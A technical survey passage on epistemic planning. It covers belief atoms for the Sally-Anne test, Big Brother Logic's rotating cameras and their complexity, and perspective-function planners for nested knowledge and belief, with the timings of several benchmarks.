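*Towards Epistemic-Doxastic Planning with Observation and Revision* (Engesser, Herzig and Perrotin, 2024) extends the approach to belief with two kinds of atom. $TBA_i\, p$ means that $i$ has a true belief about $p$, and $MBA_i\, p$ means that $i$ has a mere belief about $p$, one that isn't knowledge. An atom for "believes the truth about $p$" is not enough on its own, because an agent who doesn't believe the truth may believe the opposite or nothing at all.

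Their main example is the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to find out whether children understand false beliefs. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. The combinations of the two atoms are:

| Attitude | $TBA_i\, p$ | $MBA_i\, p$ | Sally's belief about where the marble is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | true | false | while she is in the room |
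| Lucky belief | true | true | after she has left |
| False belief | false | true | after Anne has moved the marble |
| No belief | false | false | |

When a fact changes, anyone with a mere belief about it keeps that belief, so a belief that was true by luck becomes false, and a false one becomes true by luck. If Sally looks again, $TBA$ becomes true and $MBA$ false, whatever she believed before. Looking again therefore corrects a false belief, whereas product update can leave an agent who holds one with no possible worlds.

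If all three agents are looking at the start, the same rules produce the intended ending of the coin story. When A distracts C, C's observation that A has no true belief about the coin becomes a lucky belief. When A peeks, she acquires a true belief, and C's belief about her becomes false. B is still watching, so he knows that she knows. In the version where B is not looking at first, A also has to signal him, but Engesser and colleagues don't define an action that lets an agent start watching another without also seeing the coin.

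Plan existence is still PSPACE-complete, but the extension covers only atoms up to depth 2, and agents still can't believe that "$p$ or $q$" is true without believing one of the two. Unobserved beliefs never fade, and the defined actions don't include communication.

Engesser and colleagues also point out that their atoms can't express "I know that you don't observe $p$, but I don't know what you believe about it". For example, to know that Sally no longer sees the marble, Anne must see the truth values of both $TBA_S\, p$ and $MBA_S\, p$. She then also knows whether Sally has a belief that happens to be true, a false belief, or no belief at all.

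## What does Big Brother Logic say about agents that watch one another?

With observability atoms, the person writing the planning problem specifies who sees what by hand. *Big Brother Logic* (Gasquet, Goranko and Schwarzentruber, 2014) derives who sees what from geometry. It treats each agent and its surveillance camera as one, so a camera can have knowledge. The cameras stay at fixed points in a plane but can turn, and each camera's position, direction and angle of view determine which other cameras it sees. Gasquet, Goranko and Schwarzentruber (2016) published an extended journal version.

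### Lineland and Flatland

Big Brother Logic grew out of two simpler models inspired by *Flatland*, Edwin Abbott's 1884 novel about a two-dimensional world. In *Agents that look at one another*, Balbiani, Gasquet and Schwarzentruber (2013) study agents on a line (Lineland) and in a plane (Flatland). On the line, an agent looks left or right and sees everyone on that side. In the plane, she sees everyone in the half of the plane in front of her. Agents see through one another and infinitely far, and anyone who sees an agent also sees which way that agent is looking. Every basic statement has the form $a \triangleright b$, meaning "$a$ sees $b$".

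An agent knows whatever is true in every arrangement of the agents compatible with what she sees. In all these arrangements, the agents she sees have their actual positions and directions. The others can be anywhere outside her view and face any direction.

Suppose $b$, $a$ and $c$ stand on a line in that order, with $b$ and $c$ looking right and $a$ looking left. Agent $a$ sees $b$ but not $c$, so $c$ must be on her right. She also sees that $b$ is looking right, so she knows that $b$ sees $c$.

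When agents stand on a line, statements about who sees whom are enough to describe everything that matters about their arrangement. Two agents look the same way if and only if exactly one of them sees the other. Agent $a$ stands between $b$ and $c$ if and only if she sees exactly one of them. Balbiani and colleagues use these two facts in a complete set of axioms for the line.

In the plane, what agents know depends on where they are as well as on who sees whom. Suppose $b$ sees $c$ and $d$ but not $a$. If $c$ lies on the straight line between $b$ and $d$, then $b$ knows that $a$ must see $c$ if she sees both $b$ and $d$. If $c$ lies off to one side, $b$ does not know this, even if exactly the same agents see one another. Özçep gives this example in the lecture *Knowledge and Seeing* and lists a finite description of Flatland's possible worlds as an open problem.

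### Cameras that can turn

Big Brother Logic still places the cameras in a plane, but it makes all their positions common knowledge. Gasquet and colleagues justify this by supposing that a camera can turn around and remember where the others are. But it doesn't know which way a camera outside its view is pointing.

Each camera has an angle of view of less than 360°, which it can point in any direction. The statement $a \triangleright b$ is true if $b$'s position lies within the sector that $a$ covers. A possible world is a choice of direction for every camera. The formula $K_a φ$ is true if $φ$ holds in every world where $a$ sees the same cameras as now and they point the same way as now. Two further operators describe turning:

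- $\langle a \rangle φ$ means that $a$ can turn so that $φ$ is true.
- $[a] φ$ means that $φ$ is true whichever way $a$ turns.

For three different cameras, we then have

$$K_a (b \triangleright c) \;↔\; a \triangleright b \,∧\, b \triangleright c.$$

If $a$ sees $b$, it sees which way $b$ is pointing, and it already knows where $c$ is. If $a$ does not see $b$, then for all it knows, $b$ could be pointing away from $c$. In Flatland, $a$ would usually have to see $c$ too, because otherwise it would not know where $c$ is.

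Knowledge can also be defined through turning. Camera $a$ knows $φ$ if and only if $φ$ stays true no matter how we turn the cameras that $a$ does not see. If the only cameras are $a$, $b$ and $c$, and $a$ sees $b$ but not $c$, then $K_a φ$ has the same truth value as $[c] φ$.

Unlike agents under product update, which never forget, these cameras remember positions but not directions. If $a$ turns away from $b$, it no longer knows which way $b$ is pointing, because $b$ may have turned since.

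### From infinitely many angles to finitely many views

A camera can point in infinitely many directions, but what it sees changes only when an edge of its sector passes another camera. With $k$ cameras, each of the two edges passes $k - 1$ others in a full turn. This gives at most $2k - 2$ changes, and so at most $2k - 2$ different views. In an example from Özçep, camera $a$ turns once among five others and sees, in order:

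$$\{b\},\ ∅,\ \{c\},\ ∅,\ \{d\},\ \{d,f\},\ \{d,e,f\},\ \{e,f\},\ \{e\},\ ∅.$$

After the tenth change it is back where it started. It sees nothing on three separate stretches, so there are only eight different views.

If every camera has the same view in two worlds, the same formulas are true in both. The worlds are bisimilar, because turning a camera offers the same choice of views in each, and a computer can merge them. All that remains of a world is one view for each camera. Gasquet and colleagues list the views for an example with five cameras:

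| Camera | Sets of cameras it can see at one time | Number |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $∅$, $\{b\}$, $\{b,d\}$, $\{b,d,e\}$, $\{c,d,e\}$, $\{c,e\}$, $\{c\}$ | 7 |
| $b$ | $∅$, $\{a\}$, $\{e\}$, $\{c,e\}$, $\{c,d\}$, $\{d\}$ | 6 |
| $c$ | $∅$, $\{a\}$, $\{a,d\}$, $\{a,b,d\}$, $\{b,d\}$, $\{b,e\}$, $\{e\}$ | 7 |
| $d$ | $∅$, $\{a\}$, $\{b\}$, $\{e\}$, $\{c,e\}$, $\{c\}$ | 6 |
| $e$ | $∅$, $\{b\}$, $\{b,d\}$, $\{a,b,d\}$, $\{a,d\}$, $\{a\}$ | 6 |

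The cameras turn independently, so every combination of their listed views is possible, which gives $7 · 6 · 7 · 6 · 6 = 10{,}584$ worlds. The lists are not quite complete. For instance, camera $e$ can turn towards $c$, but none of its listed views contains $c$. The true number is therefore higher, but at most $8^5 = 32{,}768$.

The number of worlds stays the same however often the cameras turn, whereas the generals' chain of worlds grows with every message. There can still be too many worlds to write out. For ten cameras, the upper limit is $18^{10}$, or about 3.6 trillion. But each world is just a list of ten views, so a computer needs very little memory to store one.

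### Where a central observer fits in

In Big Brother Logic, every agent is a camera, the same rules apply to all of them, and everyone knows where all the cameras are. The name recalls the ruler in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, whose regime watches everyone. The logic has no built-in central observer, but one can describe such an observer in it as a single agent or a group.

A single camera $g$ is a central observer if it sees all the others. It then sees every direction it needs to know and considers only the actual world possible, so $K_g φ$ is true exactly when $φ$ is. If the other cameras are $b_1, …, b_n$, the formula

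$$\langle g \rangle (g \triangleright b_1 \,∧\, … \,∧\, g \triangleright b_n)$$

says that $g$ can turn to reach this position. A camera with a 90° angle of view in the corner of a rectangular room always can, because nothing blocks its view.

A control room could instead pool the feeds of a group of cameras $G$. It would then have the group's distributed knowledge, and $D_G φ$ means that this knowledge includes $φ$. The control room knows what each camera in $G$ sees and which way every camera seen by any of them is pointing. If $G$ includes all the cameras, $D_G φ$ is true exactly when $φ$ is.

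The control room may not need every feed. In the five-camera example, suppose it receives only the feeds from $a$ and $c$, and $a$ sees $b$, $d$ and $e$. The feed from $a$ shows which way those three are pointing, and the feed from $c$ shows what $c$ sees. The control room can combine the two feeds to work out who sees whom among all five cameras, although $a$ alone does not know what $c$ sees.

Charrier, Ouchet and Schwarzentruber (2014) demonstrated the logic with real cameras, in a paper also called *Big Brother Logic*. They put motorised webcams on a table, with a red ball as the intruder. A camera that saw another should have worked out the other's direction from its own image, but for technical reasons a central computer with access to all the directions calculated what each camera would know. This computer is not an agent in the logic, and its full information does not add to what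 any camera knows.

### What the watched agents know

Since positions are common knowledge, it is also common knowledge that any camera can turn to see any other. Whether $g$ is watching $b$ right now is harder for $b$ to find out. Camera $b$ knows that $g$ is watching it only if $b$ also sees $g$:

$$K_b (g \triangleright b) \;↔\; b \triangleright g \,∧\, g \triangleright b.$$

If $g$ sees $b$ but $b$ does not see $g$, then $b$ cannot tell whether $g$ is watching. Camera $g$ knows this, because it sees that $b$ is pointing elsewhere. Camera $b$ can find out by turning towards $g$, but turning does not take it out of $g$'s view, because its position stays the same.

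If $b$ and $g$ see each other, this is common knowledge between them. In every world that $g$ considers possible, $g$ still sees $b$, and $b$ is still pointing at $g$. The same is true of every world that $b$ considers possible. So the two cameras still see each other in every world that can be reached from the actual world by following any number of their arrows.

Suppose that $g$ sees all the other cameras and $b$ sees $g$. From $g$'s direction, $b$ can work out that $g$ has everyone in view. So even if $b$ does not know whether $c$ sees $d$, it knows that $g$ knows. In the coin example, B is in the same position when he watches A peek.

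If the control room receives every feed, $b$ knows this without looking at anything. The control room knows the whole situation in every possible world, so it is common knowledge among the cameras that it does. If the control room receives every feed except $b$'s own, it knows which way $b$ is pointing only if another camera sees $b$. Camera $b$ can then be sure that the control room is watching it only if $b$ sees a camera pointing at $b$.

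### Working out what an unseen camera sees

A camera can also know something about another camera's view without seeing that camera, because the language can express some geometry. The formula

$$[a](a \triangleright b → a \triangleright c)$$

says that whichever way $a$ turns, it sees $c$ whenever it sees $b$. This is true exactly if $b$ and $c$ lie in the same direction from $a$. If the formula with $a$ and $b$ exchanged is also true, $c$ lies in the same direction from $b$ as $a$ does. Both can be true only if $c$ lies on the straight line between $a$ and $b$.

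Suppose three cameras $c_1$, $e$ and $c_2$ hang in a row on a wall, with $e$ in the middle. According to a formula that Gasquet and colleagues give as valid, if $a$ sees $c_1$ and $c_2$, then

$$K_a (b \triangleright c_1 \,∧\, b \triangleright c_2 → b \triangleright e).$$

Even if $a$ does not see $b$, it knows that $b$ must see the middle camera if $b$ sees the two at the ends. Agent $a$ does not need to see the cameras on the wall either, since it knows where they are.

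However, the formula is guaranteed to hold only if $b$'s angle of view is at most 180°. A camera with a 300° angle could see both ends of the row while the middle was in its blind spot. The journal version of *Big Brother Logic* discusses how the angles of view affect which formulas are valid.

One agent's wide angle of view can also give other agents knowledge. Suppose $b$ has a 300° angle of view and stands between $c$ and $e$. Its 60° blind spot can't cover both, so $b$ always sees at least one of them. Every agent knows this, but an agent that does not see $b$ may not know which of the two $b$ sees. With observability atoms, by contrast, an agent cannot know that "$p$ or $q$" is true without knowing which one is true.

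### Turning cameras to reach a knowledge goal

To ask whether cameras $a_1, …, a_k$ can turn so that a goal $φ$ becomes true, one can check the formula

$$\langle a_1 \rangle \langle a_2 \rangle … \langle a_k \rangle φ.$$

A plan never needs more than one turn per camera, because each camera can reach any direction in a single turn. Turning one camera does not move the others, so the order of the turns makes no difference. If a planner controls only some of the cameras, the formula contains operators only for those.

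The coin in the box can serve as an example if the coin itself becomes a camera, since the language has no plain facts. Call this camera $o$, and let "heads" mean that $o$ sees a marker $m$. Anyone who sees $o$ sees which way it is pointing, so A knows which side is up exactly if she sees $o$. There is no lid to open, because nothing in this logic can block a view, and A peeks by turning towards the coin. Her goal then has one condition for each agent:

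| Part of A's goal | Condition |
|---|---|
| A knows which side is up | $A \triangleright o$ |
| B knows that A knows | $B \triangleright A$ |
| C does not know that A knows | $¬(C \triangleright A)$ |

Turning B towards A replaces the signal, and turning C away replaces the distraction. A camera can always turn towards or away from another, so the goal is reachable wherever the agents are. As with observability atoms, C ends up unsure whether A is peeking.

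If A is cautious, she also wants to know that C does not know. She must then see that C isn't looking at her, which adds the condition $A \triangleright C$, so she needs the coin and C in view at the same time. With a 90° angle of view, she cannot see both if they are on opposite sides of her.

A formula can also include turns that the planner does not control. Suppose A wants to look at the coin without C finding out, whichever way C turns:

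$$\langle A \rangle \big(A \triangleright o \,∧\, [C] ¬K_C (A \triangleright o)\big).$$

This is never true, because C can always turn towards A and see where she is looking.

### The cost of checking a formula

The input for checking a formula contains the cameras' positions, directions and angles, but no list of possible worlds. For a planner that has already listed every world, checking takes polynomial time. Here, the worlds are only implicit in the input, and Gasquet and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete.

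Polynomial memory is enough because the computer can check the worlds one at a time, as it does with histories when plans have a limited length. To check $K_a φ$, it tries every combination of views for the cameras that $a$ does not see.

To check common knowledge, the algorithm must also decide which worlds can be reached by following any number of arrows. It uses the same repeated halving that solves classical planning in polynomial memory, so a goal of any depth, even one about common knowledge, stays within PSPACE. In the generals' problem, by contrast, each level of knowledge can add an exponential to the best known bound.

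The problem is PSPACE-hard because turning cameras can stand for choosing truth values. Gasquet and colleagues place cameras $a_0, a_1, …, a_n$ in a row and let $a_i \triangleright a_0$ represent the variable $p_i$. The statement "there is a $p_1$ such that for every $p_2$, $p_1$ or $p_2$ is true" becomes

$$\langle a_1 \rangle [a_2] (a_1 \triangleright a_0 \,∨\, a_2 \triangleright a_0).$$

It is true, because $a_1$ can turn towards $a_0$, and then it doesn't matter what $a_2$ does. The problem is just as hard without the turning operators, since knowledge operators can replace them, as in the earlier proof for actions that change no facts.

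Someone designing a surveillance system may instead want to know whether any placement of cameras makes a formula true. This satisfiability problem is also PSPACE-complete. The algorithm guesses a list of views for each camera and uses equations and inequalities over real numbers to check that some positions and angles would produce these lists. It then checks whether the cameras can turn so that the formula is true. Balbiani and colleagues had already shown that both problems are PSPACE-complete when the agents are on a line. Their algorithms for Flatland, where agents do not know all the positions, need exponential memory. They left the exact complexity for Flatland open.

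### Obstacles, movement and announcements

Real cameras have a limited range, can block one another's view and may stand behind walls. Gasquet and colleagues sketch how to add polygonal obstacles. One camera can't see another if the line between them crosses a side of a polygon. A computer can test this quickly, so checking a formula still needs only polynomial memory. They leave open how hard it is to find suitable positions for cameras around given obstacles. They expect that placing the cameras in three dimensions would complicate the geometry but not change the complexity class.

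Movement is harder to add because a moving camera has many more possible views. The exact complexity with mobile cameras was still unknown in 2014. Goranko (2018) extended the framework to mobile cameras in the talk *Logics for visual-epistemic reasoning in multi-agent systems*, which also included open problems. *What you get is what you see* (2019) uses a version with mobile cameras as a test problem for a planner.

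The 2014 paper mentions communication only as a possible extension and conjectures that it would not make the problems more complex. The journal version adds public announcements, which let cameras learn about other cameras they do not see. If someone announces that $b$ sees both ends of the row on the wall, $a$ can work out that $b$ also sees the middle.

In the demonstration, users could put hats on the cameras and make announcements to act out the muddy children puzzle. But once the announcements began, nobody could turn a camera, move the ball or change the hats. To lift this restriction, Charrier, Ouchet and Schwarzentruber planned to replace knowledge with belief and public announcements with belief revision.

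## How can a planner compute each agent's view from the state?

Big Brother Logic derives who sees what from the state, but only for cameras in a plane. In 2019, *What you get is what you see* extended this idea to other settings. For each agent, the modeller writes a function that takes any state and returns the part the agent can see. The planner uses these functions to work out who knows what. *Planning with Perspectives* (Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky, 2022) developed the method in full.

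### Perspective functions

A state here assigns a value to each variable. The values can be true and false, but also numbers such as coordinates. A perspective function $f_i$ takes a state $s$ and returns the assignments that agent $i$ sees. It must meet three conditions:

- $f_i(s) ⊆ s$. Agents see only actual values, so whatever they know is true.
- $f_i(f_i(s)) = f_i(s)$. Agents see everything they see.
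- If $s ⊆ s'$, then $f_i(s) ⊆ f_i(s')$. Adding information to a state removes nothing from view.

Agent $i$ sees a variable if it has a value in $f_i(s)$, and she sees whether a formula is true if $f_i(s)$ settles the matter. Knowledge follows as it does with observability atoms:

$$K_i φ \;↔\; φ ∧ S_i φ.$$

A perspective function returns a state, so a planner can apply another agent's function to the result. The state $f_j(f_i(s))$ is what $i$ sees of $j$'s view, and $i$ knows that $j$ knows $p$ if $p$ is true in that state.

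For the coin example, suppose the box is open. The variables are the side of the coin and, for each agent, whether she is looking at the box and whether she is peeking into it. All agents see their own two variables. Those who are looking also see who else is looking or peeking, and those who are peeking see the coin. If A and B are looking, C is not, and A is peeking, the views are:

| Agent | View |
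|---|---|
| A | everything |
| B | everything except the coin |
| C | only that C is neither looking nor peeking |

With observability atoms, the description of A's peek had to list which atoms the peek adds and removes. Here, the peek changes one ordinary variable, and the planner computes each agent's view from the new state.

### External functions

The planner's input language is Functional STRIPS, which Hector Geffner proposed in 2000. It extends classical planning with external functions, which are defined in ordinary program code. Hu and colleagues wrote theirs in C++.

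The planner searches through states as usual. When a precondition or the goal contains a knowledge formula, it passes the formula and the current state to an external function, `@check`, which returns true or false. The planner therefore evaluates only formulas that occur in the task, and only in states the search reaches. To test a single nested formula of depth 10, it needs only a chain of ten views.

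The planner can also compute common knowledge without listing nested facts. It intersects the agents' views, then repeatedly applies their perspective functions to the result and intersects again until nothing changes. Every round before the last removes at least one variable, so there are at most as many rounds as variables. For distributed knowledge, the planner takes the union of the agents' views.

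The disadvantage is that the planner cannot analyse the code. Most heuristics of classical planners need a complete description of the actions and goals in the planning language. Hu and colleagues therefore used a search that prefers states where some variable has a value that has not come up before. The modeller must also ensure that the code always finishes and meets the three conditions.

### A query with coordinates

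To obtain Big Brother Logic, the modeller supplies a geometric perspective function. It keeps the positions and angles of view of all cameras, which are common knowledge, and all other variables of the things within the camera's sector. Something lies in the sector if its direction from the camera differs from the camera's own direction by at most half the angle of view. (The formula printed in the paper uses an ordinary arctangent, which confuses ahead with behind. One needs a version that takes the signs of both coordinates into account.)

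Hu and colleagues place camera $a_1$ at (5, 5), facing north-east, and camera $a_2$ at (15, 15), facing south-west. Both have a 90° angle of view. Measured anticlockwise from east, $a_1$ covers the directions from 0° to 90° and $a_2$ those from 180° to 270°. Three objects each have a value that a camera can read if it sees the object:

| Object | Position | Direction from $a_1$ | Does $a_1$ see it? | Direction from $a_2$ | Does $a_2$ see it? |
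|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $o_1$ | (1, 1) | 225° | no | 225° | yes |
| $o_2$ | (10, 10) | 45° | yes | 225° | yes |
| $o_3$ | (19, 19) | 45° | yes | 45° | no |

Agent $a_1$ knows that $a_2$ knows the value of $o_2$. The view $f_{a_1}(s)$ contains the values of $o_2$ and $o_3$ and the direction of $a_2$, which is in $a_1$'s sector at 45°. Applying $f_{a_2}$ to this view keeps the value of $o_2$ and drops that of $o_3$. The only object value in the intersection of the two cameras' views is that of $o_2$, and a second round keeps it because the cameras see each other. The value of $o_2$ is therefore common knowledge, and the values of all three objects are distributed knowledge.

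In the planning tasks, $a_1$ can move as well as turn. One goal is that $a_1$ sees $o_3$ but $a_2$ can't tell whether it does. The planner moves $a_1$ in six steps to (−7, 16), just outside $a_2$'s sector. If $a_1$ must also know that $a_2$ can't tell, like the cautious A in the coin example, the plan needs a seventh step, a 45° turn that brings $a_2$ back into view. The planner found both plans in about a second or less. Another goal, that $a_2$ sees $o_3$, is impossible because $a_2$ cannot move or turn. The planner took 87 seconds to establish this by checking all 605,160 combinations of position and direction for $a_1$.

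### When a view leaves a formula open

A view usually lacks some variables, and a formula may mention one of them. Hu and colleagues compare three ways of evaluating such formulas.

The simplest approach treats every statement about a variable missing from an agent's view as false and its negation as true. Every formula is then either true or false in every view, so all agents know everything that is true about one another.

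The complete semantics considers every possible assignment of values to the variables missing from agent $i$'s view. The agent sees whether $φ$ is true if $φ$ has the same truth value in every resulting state. This matches the possible-worlds definition of knowledge, but the number of states to check grows exponentially with the number of missing variables, and it is infinite if a missing variable can be any real number.

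The three-valued semantics avoids this by adding the value ½ for "unknown" to 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Let $T(s, φ)$ be the value of $φ$ in a state or view $s$. A basic statement has the value ½ if $s$ lacks a variable it needs. The other rules are

$$T(s, ¬φ) = 1 - T(s, φ), \qquad T(s, φ ∧ ψ) = \min\big(T(s, φ),\, T(s, ψ)\big),$$

$$T(s, S_i φ) = \begin{cases} ½ & \text{if } T(s, φ) = ½ \text{ or } s \text{ does not contain agent } i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise, if } T(f_i(s), φ) = ½,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

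The statement "agent $i$ sees variable $v$" has the value ½ if $s$ lacks $v$ or $i$. Otherwise, its value is 1 if $v$ is in $f_i(s)$ and 0 if it is not.

If $d$ is the depth of the formula, $|φ|$ its length and $|S_G|$ the number of complete states, Hu and colleagues give the running time of one test as $Θ(d · |φ|)$ with the three-valued semantics and $Θ(d · |S_G|)$ with the complete semantics. Achieving the first bound requires some care in programming, because the rule for $S_i φ$, taken literally, evaluates $φ$ twice, once in $s$ and once in $i$'s view, so each level could double the work. For a formula like $K_a K_b p$, a program can avoid this by computing the chain of views and looking up $p$ in the last one.

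The three-valued semantics is fast because it does not reason by cases, but it therefore misses some truths. If $p$ is missing from an agent's view, $p ∨ ¬p$ has the value ½ there, so under these rules she does not know that $p$ is either true or false. Hu and colleagues prove that the semantics agrees with the complete one on logically separable formulas. Roughly, a formula is logically separable if any conclusion that follows from several of its parts together also follows from one of them alone. Tautologies such as $p ∨ ¬p$ are not logically separable.

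A's goal in the coin example passes it, but the two semantics still disagree:

| Way of evaluating | A sees the coin | B knows that she does | C does not know that she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing means false | true | true | false |
| Complete semantics | true | true | true |
| Three-valued semantics | true | false | true |

The coin is missing from B's view, so "A sees the coin" has the value ½ (unknown) there, and by the third rule B does not know that A sees the coin. But B sees A peeking, and A sees the coin whichever side is up, so B should know this. This is a counterexample to the theorem. The proof assumes that a formula with the value ½ could be either true or false, but given what B sees, "A sees the coin" must be true.

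The error is most serious when the goal is to keep someone from knowing something, because the planner may accept a plan that reveals the secret. The program behind the camera tests seems to use a different rule, since under this rule $a_1$ would have reached its first goal without moving. A modeller can avoid the problem by making "A sees the coin" a separate variable, as in the logic of observability atoms, which Hu and colleagues show to be a special case of their method. But the actions must then update that variable.

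### The tests of 2022

Hu and colleagues compared their planner with one by Muise and colleagues that translates nested beliefs into classical planning. In the Corridor problems, an agent walks along a row of rooms and announces a secret, which those in the same room and the adjacent ones hear. Some agents should learn the secret and others should not. In Grapevine, all agents have secrets of their own and share them with whoever is in the same one of two rooms. The total times in seconds were:

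| Problem | Depth | Perspective functions | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 3 agents | 1 | 0.002 | 0.18 |
| Corridor, 3 agents | 5 | 0.003 | 29.5 |
| Corridor, 8 agents | 3 | 0.009 | 15.7 |
| Grapevine, 4 agents, 8 goals | 1 | 0.048 | 0.46 |
| Grapevine, 4 agents, 8 goals | 3 | 0.138 | 30.7 |
| Grapevine, 8 agents, 8 goals | 2 | 0.269 | 228 |
| Grapevine, 8 agents, 8 goals | 3 | 0.466 | none within 10 minutes |

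In most cases, the older planner spent nearly all its time on the translation. However, the two planners did slightly different work. Perspective functions use only the current state, so an agent who has left the room no longer "sees" a secret she heard there. The encoding therefore checks the goal formulas each time someone speaks and records those that are true at that moment, whereas the older planner tracks what every agent believes throughout the plan.

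The 2019 version reported that depth did not affect performance. In the 2022 Grapevine tests with four agents and eight goals, the time spent on external calls rose by about 75% per level, from 0.044 seconds at depth 1 to 0.077 at depth 2 and 0.136 at depth 3. This growth looks more exponential than linear, but three depths are too few to be sure.

In the gossip problem, what agents know depends on all the earlier calls. Hu and colleagues' best encoding stores the sequence of calls in the state. When the planner tests a formula, the external function replays the calls, tracking only what is relevant to that formula. Hu and colleagues compared this encoding with Cooper and colleagues' translation of the gossip problem into classical planning. For five agents and a single goal of depth 5, the replay took 8 seconds and the translation took 451 seconds. When the goal consisted of all 15,625 statements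 of that depth, the replay took 559 seconds and the translation took 60 seconds.

Hu and colleagues also tested a social network in which people can read the posts on their friends' pages. One goal is for $a$ to learn all three parts of a secret without anyone else doing so. The planner posts one part on $a$'s own page and one each on the pages of two friends, $b$ and $c$, who are not friends with each other. Another goal, organising a surprise party for $a$, is impossible because $a$ can read everything $c$ can read. It becomes possible if $c$ befriends $e$, whose page $a$ cannot read.

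### Believing what one last saw

Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky extended the method to belief in 2023, in *Planning with Multi-agent Belief Using Justified Perspectives*. An agent believes that a variable still has the value she last saw, unless she has seen evidence to the contrary. The functions now need the whole sequence of states since the start of the plan. The old perspective function, renamed the observation function $O_i$, still says what an agent sees at one moment. The new function $f_i$ turns a sequence of states into the sequence that $i$ believes took place. For each time $t$ and variable $v$, it does the following:

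1. It finds the last time $m$, up to $t$, at which $i$ saw $v$. If there is none, $i$ has no belief about $v$.
2. It looks up the value of $v$ at time $m$. If the input sequence has no value there, it takes the latest earlier value, or failing that, the first later value up to $t$.

Agent $i$ believes $φ$ if $φ$ is true in the last state of this sequence. Nesting works as before, so $f_i(f_j(\vec{s}))$ is what $j$ believes that $i$ believes about the sequence $\vec{s}$.

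The second step fills gaps only when one agent reasons about another. Suppose $a$ looks into a box with a coin and turns away, and $b$, who saw her look, then looks too and sees heads. While $b$ is still looking, the coin flips to tails. Agent $b$ now believes the coin shows tails, but he believes that $a$ believes it shows heads. He did not know which side was up when $a$ looked, so the function takes the first value he saw afterwards. If the coin had also flipped between the two looks, $a$ would have seen tails, and his belief about her would be wrong. Hu and colleagues concede that no rule is right in every case.

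An agent corrects a false belief by looking again, because the new value replaces the remembered one. One test takes $Θ(d · |V|^2 · |\vec{s}|^3)$ time, where $|V|$ is the number of variables and $|\vec{s}|$ is the length of the sequence, so tests become slower as plans get longer.

A later version of the model fixes the problem with A's goal by filling every gap in a view with a placeholder that means "no value". Suppose all three agents are looking at the start, and A distracts C, opens the box and peeks. B's view now includes the coin, with a placeholder for its value, and shows A peeking, so B believes that A sees the coin. C last saw A not peeking, so C falsely believes that A does not see it. Both beliefs match the ending of the original story.

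In the 2023 tests, Hu and colleagues' planner used plain breadth-first search and Python code. On Corridor problems with five agents and depth 5, it took 0.5 seconds, while Muise and colleagues' older planner took 1,349 seconds. At depth 1, the older planner was slightly faster. The 2022 result was reversed on Grapevine, where Hu and colleagues' planner took 5,708 seconds with four agents, four goals and depth 2, and the older one took 9.7. With eight agents and four goals, the new planner did not finish within 100 minutes. Agents in this version may share only secrets they have a belief about, so the planner has to test beliefs before every sharing action. In the four-agent problem, it made over a million such tests because the blind search generated 220,022 states, while the older planner needed 130.

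Remembered values also become outdated when things change by themselves. In *Beyond Static Assumptions*, Hu, Li and Xu (2026) let agents predict a changing value from what they have observed. In one example, $a$'s secret is a number that grows by 1 at every step. Agents $b$ and $c$ hear her say 4 at step 1 and 6 at step 3. Then $c$ leaves the room, and at step 6 $a$ lies to $b$, saying the number is 7. Both agents draw a straight line through the last two numbers they heard, so at step 7 $c$ correctly believes the number is 10, while $b$ believes it is 7.33. In their tests, checking a belief of depth 1, 3 and 5 took on average 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40 milliseconds, rising linearly with depth. They found no other planner to compare with, since none handles nested beliefs about predicted values.

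### A common belief that is false

In the 2022 formulation, common knowledge required the agents to see something at the same time. *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* (Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky, 2024) shows that agents with memory can form a common belief without ever having had common knowledge. From the actual sequence of states, the planner computes the sequence each agent believes happened. It then applies every agent's function to each of these sequences, and repeats this until the set of sequences stops changing. A formula is a common belief if it is true at the end of every sequence in the set.

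In their example, a box contains a number $n$, which is 2 at the start. Agents $a$ and $b$ can look into the box, but not at the same time, and each always sees whether the other is looking. A hidden agent can change the number. To make the common belief false, we can add three steps to their plan:

| Step | Actual $n$ | $a$ believes | $b$ believes | $a$ believes that $b$ believes | $b$ believes that $a$ believes |
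|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ looks | 2 | 2 | – | – | – |
| $a$ turns away | 2 | 2 | – | – | – |
| $n$ falls by 1 | 1 | 2 | – | – | – |
| $b$ looks | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $b$ turns away | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $n$ rises by 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $n$ rises by 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The first round produces the sequences in the columns for $a$'s and $b$'s beliefs. The second adds the sequence for what $a$ believes that $b$ believes, which differs from $a$'s own because it starts later. The sequence for what $b$ believes that $a$ believes is the same as $b$'s own. The third round adds nothing, so the set is complete. The three sequences end in 2, 1 and 2, so $a$ and $b$ commonly believe that $n$ is less than 3, although $n$ is now 3.

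The two agents believe different values of $n$, but each thinks they agree. Agent $a$ believes it is a common belief that $n = 2$, and $b$ believes it is a common belief that $n = 1$. One test problem has exactly this situation as its goal, and the planner found a four-step plan for it in 0.12 seconds.

If $a$ and $b$ pooled their beliefs, they would have to settle the conflict. Hu and colleagues define distributed belief by taking, for each variable, the value that someone in the group saw most recently. Here that value is 1, which $b$ saw after $a$ looked.

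In the worst case, the number of rounds is exponential in the number of variables times the length of the sequence, but it never exceeded five in the tests. The slowest problem, a Grapevine task with four agents, took 152 seconds. Its goal was for everyone to believe that everyone believes a secret, without this being a common belief. Hu and colleagues knew of no other planner that handles common or distributed belief.

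### Knowing that one of two things is true

A perspective function returns a single partial state, whereas an epistemic state gives a set of possible worlds. Each variable in an agent's view either has its value or is missing. An agent therefore cannot know that a key is in box 1 or box 2 without knowing which, a limit that observability atoms share. A goal can require the agent to know that the key is in one of the two boxes, but the planner will count it as reached only if she sees where the key is.

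Hu and colleagues recover such knowledge by changing the variables. For the muddy children puzzle, they use one variable for each possible number of muddy children instead of a single variable for the number. A child who still has two of these variables in her view knows that the number of muddy children is one of the two corresponding numbers, and each round of silence removes a variable.

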